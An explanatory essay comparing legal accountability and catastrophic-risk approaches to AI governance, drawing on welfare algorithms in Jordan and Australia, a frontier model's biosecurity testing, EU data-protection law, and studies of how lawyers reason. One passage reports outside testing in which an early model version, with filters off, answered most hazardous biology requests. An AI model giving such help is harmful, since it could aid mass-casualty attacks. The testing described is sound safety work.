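# Legal accountability and catastrophic-risk reduction as approaches to AI governance

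## Two questions to ask of an AI system

AI governance is the body of laws, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. People who work on it tend to judge it in one of two ways. Many lawyers take an accountability-centred approach and ask whether identifiable people can obtain reasons, challenge decisions and hold someone responsible. Many AI safety researchers take an outcome-centred approach and ask how a rule changes total expected harm, including harm that is unlikely but very large. Both questions apply to a refused welfare payment and to the release of a dangerous model, although the lawyers' question more obviously fits the first and the researchers' question the second. In each case, the less obvious question is often the more useful one to ask.

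### A family refused a benefit

Jordan's government launched Takaful, a cash-transfer programme for poor households, in 2019 with help from the World Bank. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the programme selects recipients. The National Aid Fund, which runs it, first screens out households that fail basic eligibility tests. An algorithm then estimates the income and wealth of the rest from 57 weighted indicators and ranks them from least poor to poorest. The fund enrols the poorest first until the places run out. The remaining applicants get a text message or an online notice that they are "not among the poorest".

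Mariam, who lives in one of the poorest villages in the country, told the organisation that her family received payments in 2021 and lost them in 2022. She blames the car, which the family uses to fetch water and cannot always afford to fuel. She may well be right. According to the fund, a car less than five years old disqualifies a household, and an older one counts against it. But Mariam can't check, because the fund won't publish the full list of indicators or their weights.

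Under the accountability-centred approach, the question is who may complain, to whom, and what they can get. Takaful has an appeals process, but an appeal is of little use to an applicant who can't tell which fact led to her rejection. Human Rights Watch therefore wants the government to publish the indicators and weights, put more staff on appeals, and let people correct the records that agencies hold about them. A family that wins its appeal receives between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

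The outcome-centred questions are how many poor families the formula wrongly leaves out, how badly they suffer, and what would reduce their number. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so the fund had to turn away about 280,000 under any formula. The World Bank defends the programme by its outcomes, calling it "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective" in Jordan. Individual appeals look less useful by this standard. If the number of places is fixed, a family that wins its appeal takes a place from another family, and total hardship falls only if the winning family is poorer.

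Complaints can also show how a system errs. The fund treats heavy electricity use as a sign of higher income. Nearly everyone who talked to Human Rights Watch about electricity reported using 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, against a national median of 300, and one likely reason is that poorer families live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. The organisation interviewed only 36 Takaful applicants or families, far too few to show how often the formula errs, but their accounts reveal a flaw that anybody trying to improve it would want to know about. The organisation also asks for published error rates, an outcome-centred demand, and its main recommendation is to replace the ranking with universal benefits for groups such as children and older people.

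American states are now making similar choices. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI that flags possible problems in food-assistance cases. Most states whose payment error rate is 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay for part of the benefits themselves, which gives them a strong reason to lower the rate. A finance executive Blake quotes points out that a state could also save money by demanding so much verification that eligible people give up. The people who lost their food assistance would notice this even if an official watching only the aggregate figure missed it, which is a good outcome-centred reason to give them somewhere to complain.

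### A model that might help someone kill thousands

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's assessment, which put the model at the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, High means the model could meaningfully help a person with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

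Outside testers had the model for about three weeks before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its separate filtering software switched off, refused only about 2 percent of the requests in a test of hazardous biology tasks. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a backup layer. SecureBio thinks the backup still matters because users sometimes find ways around the filters.

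This case is well suited to the outcome-centred approach, which involves estimating how likely the model is to contribute to an attack, how many people would die, and what would lower either number. The usual way to combine the first two estimates is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a release adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is ten deaths, and a safeguard that halves the chance reduces the expected loss to five. By this measure, the release is as bad as a product that is certain to kill ten people, though there is real dispute about whether the two should be treated as equivalent.

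Nobody has a trustworthy figure for the probability, so OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. The company leans towards caution when the tests are unclear. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), written in August about a then-unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the highest level of hacking capability and was pausing internal work with the model wherever security fell short of its new requirements. A plaintiff in a lawsuit normally has to prove her case, but here a failure to disprove the danger was enough to stop some of the work.

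In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is evidence that people try to use AI for this purpose, but much weaker evidence about how close anyone has come to succeeding.

The lawyer's question about the release is who may complain. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. SecureBio comes closest to an outside objector, and it could test the model because OpenAI gave it access. The people who might die get no notice or hearing because nobody knows who they are. Survivors of an attack could sue, but OpenAI closely tracks only capabilities whose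 harms would be immediate or could not feasibly be repaired, and few companies could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

So the usual legal remedies fit badly. The question is still worth asking because it shows that the company with the most to gain from a release also decides whether the release is safe enough. That should also worry someone who cares only about expected loss, because a developer under commercial pressure may well underestimate the risk.

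### The basic legal and risk terms

A right is a claim that other people have to respect even when ignoring it would produce a better overall outcome. Few rights are absolute. Governments may restrict many of them for good enough reasons, but they have to state their reasons, and a court can reject them.

Due process means the procedures owed to a person before or after an authority decides against them. FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* describes the core of the American rule as notice and a hearing, in a form that suits the case. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, which a person may largely lack even with a formal right of appeal. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability* gives two reasons why someone wrongly denied a benefit may struggle to appeal against an AI system. The owner may keep its workings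 secret to protect intellectual property, or the system may be too complicated for anyone but a specialist to understand. Mariam's problem is secrecy, which is easier to fix than complexity because the fund could end it immediately by publishing a table.

Tort law lets people sue for injuries that others have caused them outside a contract. After an AI-assisted attack, what the victims had to prove would depend on which of tort law's two main standards applied. Under negligence, they would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for example by leaving out a safeguard that a careful company would have used. Under strict liability, they would have to show that the developer caused the harm, even if it had been careful. Causation could be hard to prove under either standard if the attacker also used textbooks and other people's software.

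Lawyers also distinguish ex ante rules, which apply before harm happens, such as a licence or a required test, from ex post rules, which apply afterwards, such as liability to pay damages. OpenAI's promise to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready works like an ex ante rule, except that the company wrote it for itself and can change it.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, but there is no agreed threshold for how large. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or about $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is at least a hundred times higher in money. Two people can therefore use "catastrophic" to mean events as different as a bad factory explosion and a pandemic. Lawmakers also need a precise definition of "frontier model". SB 53 bases its definition on the amount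 of computation used in training, with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Where the approaches came from

The accountability-centred approach is much older than AI. It draws first on administrative law, which governs how officials treat the people under their power. In 1970 the US Supreme Court held, in Goldberg v. Kelly, that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. Anti-discrimination law added the idea that a neutral-looking test can be unlawful if it shuts out one group without good reason. Takaful shows how easily this idea applies to algorithms. Its formula counts only the Jordanian members of a household. Jordanian women, unlike Jordanian men, cannot pass their citizenship to a foreign spouse and children, so a woman with such a family counts as a household of one.

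From the 1970s, European data-protection laws gave people rights to see and correct the records that organisations keep on them, and later a right to contest some fully automated decisions. Where national law did not cover a case, people could invoke human-rights treaties. Human Rights Watch (2019), in a submission to the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, assessed automated welfare systems against the treaty rights to privacy and social security. Around that time, campaigners in the Netherlands sued over SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit fraud, and won. A legal expert quoted in The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost* believed the case was one of the first of its kind to rest on human-rights treaties.

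Much of this law grew out of individual stories. Bradley Ledgerwood, a disabled American, had his paid care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 when his state adopted a new algorithm, although his condition had not changed, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), written by his lawyers' allies. People who start from stories like his tend to put procedure first. *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a Just Security article by human-rights advocates, calls procedural rights "the bedrock for effective AI governance" and argues for liability and remedies that courts and oversight bodies can enforce. It also objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

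The outcome-centred approach has its oldest practical root in engineering. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) places AI safety in the same tradition as aviation, nuclear power and medicines, whose engineers and regulators learned to build in redundancy, monitor continuously and revise their standards as evidence came in. Nuclear engineers went furthest in quantifying risk. By the 1970s they were estimating the chance of a reactor accident by multiplying the chances that each pump, valve and operator would fail.

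Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, justified the multiplication. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising an expected value. Existential-risk research then considered much larger harms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that disasters which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects should be treated as a separate class, partly because nobody could learn from the first one. Aviation became safe through trial and error, but that method cannot work for such disasters, which explains why many safety researchers put so much weight on acting before anyone is harmed.

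OpenAI expresses this attitude in a footnote to its framework, saying that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, applies the same thinking to government in its AI Safety Newsletter. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments cannot track and respond to the risks unless developers disclose what their systems can do and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The purpose of disclosure here is to estimate danger, whereas a human-rights lawyer might support the same duty because a victim needs the documents to sue.

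### Lawyers who count and researchers who argue from rights

A person's profession doesn't reliably indicate their approach. Law-and-economics scholars, who have been influential in American law schools for half a century, judge liability mainly by whether the threat of paying leads people to take worthwhile precautions. Expected loss also appears in the law of negligence. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if they omit a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the injury times its gravity. On that test, omitting a $10,000 safeguard that would have removed a 1-in-100 chance of a $5 million loss is negligent, because the expected loss is $50,000.

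Due process can also be defended by its outcomes, because hearings catch mistakes. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1951, in an opinion quoted in *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil*, that "no better instrument has been devised for arriving at truth" than notice and a chance to answer. Most lawyers would add that people deserve a hearing even when it doesn't change the outcome, and the two approaches differ on that point.

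Most AI safety researchers do not work on extinction either. Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes. The review predates the recent surge in capabilities, so the proportions may have changed. Some researchers who do worry about extinction object that a handful of companies are exposing everyone else to a risk of death without their consent. This objection would stand even if the technology's expected benefits outweighed the expected loss.

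Psychologists have run experiments on whether legal training changes how people reason, and the law professor Margot Kaminski has criticised lawmakers for treating AI harms chiefly as risks to manage. Even so, the tendencies affect what people propose. A lawyer shown the Takaful formula will probably ask for the weights, while a risk analyst will probably ask for the error rate. The National Aid Fund had published neither when Human Rights Watch made its recommendations.

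## What legal training changes in how people reason

Martínez and Tobia (2023), in *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*, quote a 1927 letter by Felix Frankfurter, then teaching at Harvard: "the law and the lawyers are what the law schools make them." If Frankfurter was right, training might explain why lawyers tend to ask about hearings and remedies while safety researchers tend to ask about expected harm. But the difference may instead come from selection, if people who already care about individual grievances are more likely to apply to law school, or from employment, since a lawyer who spends her days on particular clients would probably think about particular people whatever she had studied. The evidence that training changes what people worry about is much weaker than the evidence that it changes some reasoning skills, which is decent.

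### Reasoning before and after law school

In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. Most psychologists at the time doubted that studying one subject could improve reasoning about others, because experiments had shown that practice at one task rarely improved performance on another. Lehman and colleagues thought graduate school was a better place to look for such an effect, because students spend years applying the same rules to many kinds of problem.

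In the autumn of 1983, researchers tested 213 of the 241 first-year students in law, 127 of 133 in medicine, 25 of 27 in psychology and 31 of 32 in chemistry. They compared these students with more advanced ones, testing 50 of a sample of 60 in law, 48 of 55 in medicine, 33 of 36 in psychology and 26 of 52 in chemistry, where many students had dropped out. Because the year groups could have differed from the start, the researchers also retested first-years at the beginning of their third year, using a different version of the test.

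Some questions tested statistical reasoning. In one, students had to say why the leading baseball batter averages about .450 after two weeks, although nobody has ever finished a season at that level. The best answer is luck, which evens out over more games. Other questions tested whether students could spot a bad comparison. In one, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12 percent fall in crime, and the most damaging reply is that crime fell by 18 percent in the two most similar cities nearby. The researchers combined these questions into a single score for statistical and methodological reasoning.

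Conditional reasoning concerns rules of the form "if p, then q". In one problem, a health official at Manila airport must check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. She can see one side of each of four forms, which read "transit", "entering", "cholera, hepatitis" and "typhoid". She needs to turn over the "entering" and "typhoid" forms, because only those passengers could be breaking the rule. Similarly, an inspector enforcing a rule that every frontier model must undergo a safety test would need to check whether the frontier models had been tested and whether any untested models were frontier models.

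The table gives the results for students who took the test twice. A t value is the average gain divided by its standard error, a measure of how far the average might be off by chance. With samples of this size, researchers usually call a value above about 2 significant.

| Field | Students retested | t, statistical and methodological | t, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 77 of 88 | 1.17 | 2.91 |
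| Medicine | 87 of 91 | 3.09 | 3.22 |
| Psychology | 24 of 25 | 5.37 | 2.29 |
| Chemistry | 18 of 31 | below 1 | below 1 |

Dividing a t value by the square root of the number of students gives a rough estimate of the gain relative to how much individual students' changes varied. For statistical and methodological reasoning, this estimate is about 1.1 in psychology, 0.33 in medicine and 0.13 in law. Law students may have improved a little, but too little to distinguish from chance. The comparison between year groups showed the same pattern, and the differences between fields were statistically significant in both designs (p < .001).

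The evidence on conditional reasoning is weaker. Law students' gain was clear when the researchers followed the same people (p below .005), but no field's gain was significant in the comparison between year groups. The fields did not differ significantly in how much they improved in either design. So there is good evidence that Michigan's law students got better at these problems, but only suggestive evidence that law school helped them more than a chemistry degree would have.

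Lehman and colleagues think law students improved because law school drills them in permissions (what someone must do before they may do something else) and obligations (what someone owes once an event has happened). Checking whether anyone has broken such a rule takes the same steps as checking an "if p, then q" statement in logic. Earlier experiments by the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak make this explanation plausible. About 60 percent of people solved an abstract puzzle about needing to meet a condition before acting, but only 20 percent solved a logically identical puzzle about letters and numbers on cards. In related experiments, a whole course in formal logic didn't help people with such puzzles, but brief training in obligations did.

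Law school spends little time on variation and uncertain causes, which would explain why law students' scores on statistical reasoning stayed flat. Michigan's medical students got a pamphlet on statistics and read original studies. Their teachers also told them how often diagnostic tests give wrong results and how much the tests cost, then asked whether the students would pay for a test for a particular patient.

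Selection can't easily explain the statistical gap. The students who took the test twice started with no significant difference between the four fields in either kind of reasoning, so the gap opened during graduate school. The researchers confirmed with separate groups of medical and law students that retesting alone didn't raise scores. But students weren't randomly assigned to fields, and those who choose psychology may be more ready to learn statistics even if they don't start out better at it.

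The researchers repeated the comparison between year groups at the University of California, Los Angeles, but only with psychology and chemistry students. In the social branches of psychology, third-years got 64 percent of the statistical and methodological questions right, against 41 percent for first-years. Neither the chemists nor the students in the more biological branches of psychology improved significantly. So a scientific education does not guarantee that safety researchers reason well about probability. Machine learning graduates may well resemble the social psychologists, because their subject is statistical, but the study included no computer scientists.

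The test also measured skill, not values. Someone can be excellent at probability and still think that a family that was denied a benefit deserves a hearing.

### What the job demands

American law schools promise to teach students to "think like a lawyer". According to Ellsworth's *Legal Reasoning* (2005), they mostly mean reasoning by analogy, in which students look for earlier cases that resemble the present one and work out which similarities matter. For example, the defendant's state of mind is usually relevant, unlike his name. Scientists also compare cases, so the method alone doesn't set lawyers apart. Ellsworth puts more weight on what judges must do with the method.

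A scientist with unclear evidence can wait and run another experiment, but a judge has to decide on the material in front of her, usually for one side or the other. Ellsworth argues that these constraints push judges towards sharp categories (a parent is fit or unfit) and a distrust of probabilities, which also appears in courts' resistance to purely statistical proof. They can also make mistakes hard to correct. In 1970, when there was almost no research on the question, the US Supreme Court held that a jury of six works as well as a jury of twelve. Many of the studies that followed suggested that twelve jurors deliberate more thoroughly, but by then the ruling was precedent.

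This explanation attributes the habit to lawyers' work, so if it's right, lawyers who leave the courtroom for AI policy should lose some of the habit. But it is probably incomplete. Ellsworth herself compares the judge's task to a doctor's, since both have to reach a decision about one individual, yet Michigan's medical students improved at statistics and its law students didn't. Evidently, people who have to decide individual cases can still learn to reason about probability if someone teaches them.

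Judges also have some ability to reason about probability. In 2001 the law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the judge Andrew Wistrich published tests of 167 US magistrate judges. One problem involved a barrel that broke loose at a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secured barrels carelessly 1 time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90 percent chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one had a 1 percent chance. Out of 100,000 barrels, 100 are secured carelessly and 90 of those break loose, while 99,900 are secured properly and 999 of those break loose. The chance that carelessness caused the accident is therefore 90 in 1,089, or about 8 percent. Roughly two in five judges picked the right range, and about as many picked the highest one, above 75 percent. That's a poor result, but people without legal training also tend to do badly on problems like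 this.

### Concern for people not yet born

Survey evidence suggests that legal training does not limit people's concern to identifiable claimants. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter report asking 516 legal academics from leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world to rate, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects various groups and how much it should. For people living more than 100 years from now, respondents wanted about two and a half to three times the protection they thought the law provides. This was roughly equal to the protection they thought living people already have. Most (74.5 percent) agreed that there are feasible, predictable legal ways to influence the world 100 or more years ahead, and 40.9 percent agreed for 1,000 years or more.

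Respondents were less confident about AI. According to an article from the Environmental Law Institute, 84 percent saw feasible and predictable legal ways to affect the long-term future through work on climate change, compared with 66 percent for nuclear war, 65 percent for biological risks and 56 percent for AI, the lowest figure of the seven areas asked about. In Hear This Idea's interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter suggested that people know more about how to limit climate change than about how to solve the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to do what people intend. The survey predates ChatGPT and the first laws on frontier models, so lawyers may be more confident about AI now.

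There are reasons to discount the headline figures. Respondents could ask for more protection for future people without taking it from anyone else. As Riley Harris points out in a summary of the survey, they also wanted more protection for the present generation, and still put it ahead of future ones. Some answers are also inconsistent. Eighty-six percent of respondents saw workable ways to influence the next century and beyond through environmental law, but only 74.5 percent saw them through law as a whole, which includes environmental law. Winter and Martínez suspect the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a specific possibility as more likely than a broader one that contains it. Respondents may partly have been reacting to the word "environmental".

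Winter and Martínez also had a stake in finding that lawyers agreed with them, though that does not make their numbers wrong. They had launched the Legal Priorities Project, which later became the Institute for Law & AI, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. The project introduced itself as a new organisation within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into reducing existential risk. By July 2022 it had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, one of the movement's grantmakers, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Institute for Law and AI*.

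Of the respondents, 88.6 percent were professors and 80.4 percent were at least somewhat liberal. Practising lawyers might well have answered differently. People who care about future generations were probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them.

Martínez and Winter asked more than 1,000 American adults the same rating questions they had asked legal academics and got much the same pattern. Among the academics, the type of legal training made no clear difference. So law school probably neither creates nor destroys concern for the distant future. A lawyer who responds to a dangerous AI system by proposing an appeals process may care about the same outcomes as everyone else and propose it because she knows how to design one.

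### Evidence from people who work on AI

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from two conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added 1,397 papers from AI companies, institutes and individual researchers to the 383 in their earlier review. They used software to compare the vocabulary of titles and abstracts. One of them then assigned each paper by hand to up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

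AI ethics and AI safety research differ much as the accountability-centred and outcome-centred approaches do. Words about injustice, racial disparity and recourse appeared mainly in the ethics papers, and words about catastrophic risk, bugs and backdoor attacks mainly in the safety papers. Ethics researchers often worked with the people a system affects, but safety researchers almost never did. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque systems and weak governance. Ethics researchers wanted explanations so that somebody could answer for a system's failures, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent failures. Ethics researchers saw governance mainly as a way to assign liability and keep systems accountable. Safety researchers more often wanted it to keep systems robust and reliable throughout their use.

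Some of this difference comes from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers, since a conference with "accountability" in its name will attract papers about accountability. They acknowledge that their collection leaves out legal and governance research published elsewhere, which includes law journals. The collection therefore can't show what lawyers think. But the accountability-centred approach is prominent at two conferences run by computing societies, so a law degree can't be the only way people come to it. The safety papers have also become more similar to the ethics papers over time, though part of this may be because AI writing tools make everyone's prose more alike.

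Several recent surveys of AI experts do not treat lawyers as a separate group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its 272 experts by region, employer and the risks they specialise in. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) groups its 111 participants by job, and all of them have graduate coursework or work experience in machine learning, which rules out most lawyers. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) has a single category for ethics, legal and governance people, which made up 6 percent of its 54 respondents, or about three people. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) included eight academics in AI governance, law and ethics in its first round and six in its second.

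*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics: 32 in technical work, 26 in sociotechnical work (on how people and AI systems affect one another), 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as ethics. The technical researchers tended to value research with human participants less and to collaborate less across disciplines. This could plausibly affect policy, because someone who distrusts interviews will give less weight to 36 families' accounts of a welfare algorithm. In follow-up interviews, however, several technical researchers complained that their own field reduces complicated harms to a single number. The questions were about research methods, so the results don't show which laws the respondents would support.

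*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examines 74 articles about AI in Swedish newspapers, 31 of them by academics, whom it sorts by discipline. Computer science was the most common discipline, but no computer scientist wrote an article about long-term risk. Those who did were most often mathematicians, economists or philosophers. The numbers are very small, and the sample covers only people who chose to write for a newspaper, but the result is a reason not to equate technical training with worry about catastrophe.

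Martínez and Tobia surveyed more than 600 American law professors and found that over 80 percent endorsed negligence as the default standard for accidents, while roughly 20 percent endorsed strict liability. Learned Hand's test for negligence depends on expected loss, so the result does little to suggest that the profession is indifferent to outcomes. But the question was about accidents in general, and a professor could favour negligence for car crashes and strict liability for frontier models.

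None of these studies links a person's degree to the AI rules they propose. A researcher could test the link by asking law students and machine-learning students what they would change in the same draft AI bill, once when they enrol and again when they graduate. To measure the effect of employment, the researcher would have to follow them into work and compare, say, lawyers at AI companies with former classmates at legal-aid offices. Law students who take much the same courses can still choose different work. The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018, but most students there did not go on to work on existential risk.

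## How a person challenges a decision made with AI

When a legal-aid lawyer helps a client challenge the loss of a benefit, automation can cause trouble at every step. The client first has to learn of the decision (notice) and why the agency made it (reasons). She then needs the evidence behind it, a human being with the power to change it, an appeal to somebody independent, and a remedy such as back pay. If she wins, her case may also set a precedent, a ruling that binds later cases.

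### Notice, reasons and evidence

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes early failures of automated systems in American states. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its public health insurance in six months. Some systems cut benefits without warning. Others identified parents who supposedly owed child support, and a parent who never hears of such a claim can lose in court by default. In Los Angeles County, more than 70 percent of paternity findings were defaults, and more than a fifth of those involved innocent people.

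A notice is of little use without reasons, and Colorado's system sometimes gave only "Eligibility Denied". Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then sleeps on the street. Federal food-stamp rules count her as homeless, which could raise her allowance, but the system classifies her as not homeless. Her caseworker may have recorded the stay wrongly, or the programmers may have got the rule wrong, since they changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code. The system kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each decision), so nobody could tell which had happened. The cause matters because a caseworker can correct one file, but a coding error affects everyone in the woman's position.

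EU law gives people more help getting the evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on who must provide this information and how much they must provide.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lender had made the actual decision, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on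 it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency's explanation suggested that her credit was very good. The CJEU ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms she could understand. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. An agency that claims trade secrecy has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. By this standard, even publishing Takaful's 57 weights might not be enough for Mariam, who needs to know whether the car made the difference.

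A person challenging a decision made with AI is probably hindered more often by secrecy than by the system's complexity. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do. Most used decades-old statistical methods and fairly few variables.

### Human review

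Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

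The word "solely" limits these protections. According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, the ban doesn't cover a decision if a person has the power to review the machine's result on the merits and actually uses that power. An official who approves whatever appears on the screen doesn't meet that test, but an applicant will struggle to prove that the official did this. Even a conscientious reviewer may have automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over contrary evidence. Citron points out that an appeal may not help, because hearing officers can share the bias, and courts usually disqualify an officer only for a personal stake in the case.

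The ban is under negotiation. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the European Commission wanted to abandon it and make automated decisions easier. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the Commission's change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the states agreed in October 2026 on a position for talks with the European Parliament.

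A right to contest also needs a procedure. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an American version of the right, to add to rules that govern whole systems. They distinguish schemes that fix the details in advance from schemes that leave them for someone to work out later. Article 22 is closer to the second kind, with no deadline and no description of a proper review. American credit-card law, another of their examples, gives a customer 60 days to dispute a charge and the card issuer at most 90 days to resolve it. Fixed deadlines are easier to enforce, although they suit billing errors better than arguments about whether a score is fair. (The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for some high-risk systems, and the Council of Europe's AI convention requires remedies.)

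### How much procedure is worth paying for

American courts use a test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- the importance of what the person stands to lose;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra procedure would reduce it;
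- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost. The court thought that disability decisions rested mostly on fairly reliable medical reports, and he could have a full hearing afterwards.

The test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Roughly, the government must add a safeguard if its cost is less than the reduction in the chance of error multiplied by the harm an error does. A leading case on due process therefore relies on outcome-centred reasoning. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained in 1976 that the test ignored the dignity of the person affected.

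Citron objects that courts weigh costs and benefits incorrectly for software. Suppose (with invented figures) that a claimant wants an expert to examine the code behind a refusal that cost her $5,000. The expert costs $50,000 and has a 40 percent chance of finding a fault that reverses the decision. The expected benefit to her is $2,000, so a court would deny the request. But if the same fault would have cost 1,000 people $5,000 each, the expected benefit is $2 million. Repairing software helps later claimants at almost no extra cost, unlike ordinary hearings, which cost about the same for each claimant.

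The larger figure is right only if the agency fixes the software after losing a case. Australia's government kept using the software even after it had lost repeatedly.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. Staff followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year. After automating the work, the agency expected to make about 783,000 checks in 2016–17, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation.

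The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. If a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, Robodebt counted A$500 of income for each fortnight she was on benefits. Unless she could disprove this, often with years-old payslips, the agency would demand money back.

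An early appeal exposed the flaw in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The agency accepted its losses in individual cases but kept using averages for everyone else. Decisions at that level of the tribunal weren't published and didn't bind the agency in other cases. By not appealing, the agency also avoided a published ruling from the level above. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency wiped out her debt, which left the court with little to decide and other people without a precedent.

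A second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in November 2019 when the government conceded that her debt had no proper legal basis. The government stopped relying on averages alone that month. The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, the royal commission into the scheme called it "crude and cruel".

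Checking outcomes could have exposed Robodebt sooner. Officials could have compared a random sample of a few hundred debts with payslips to find out how many were wrong. Instead, the government tracked how much money it expected to save.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

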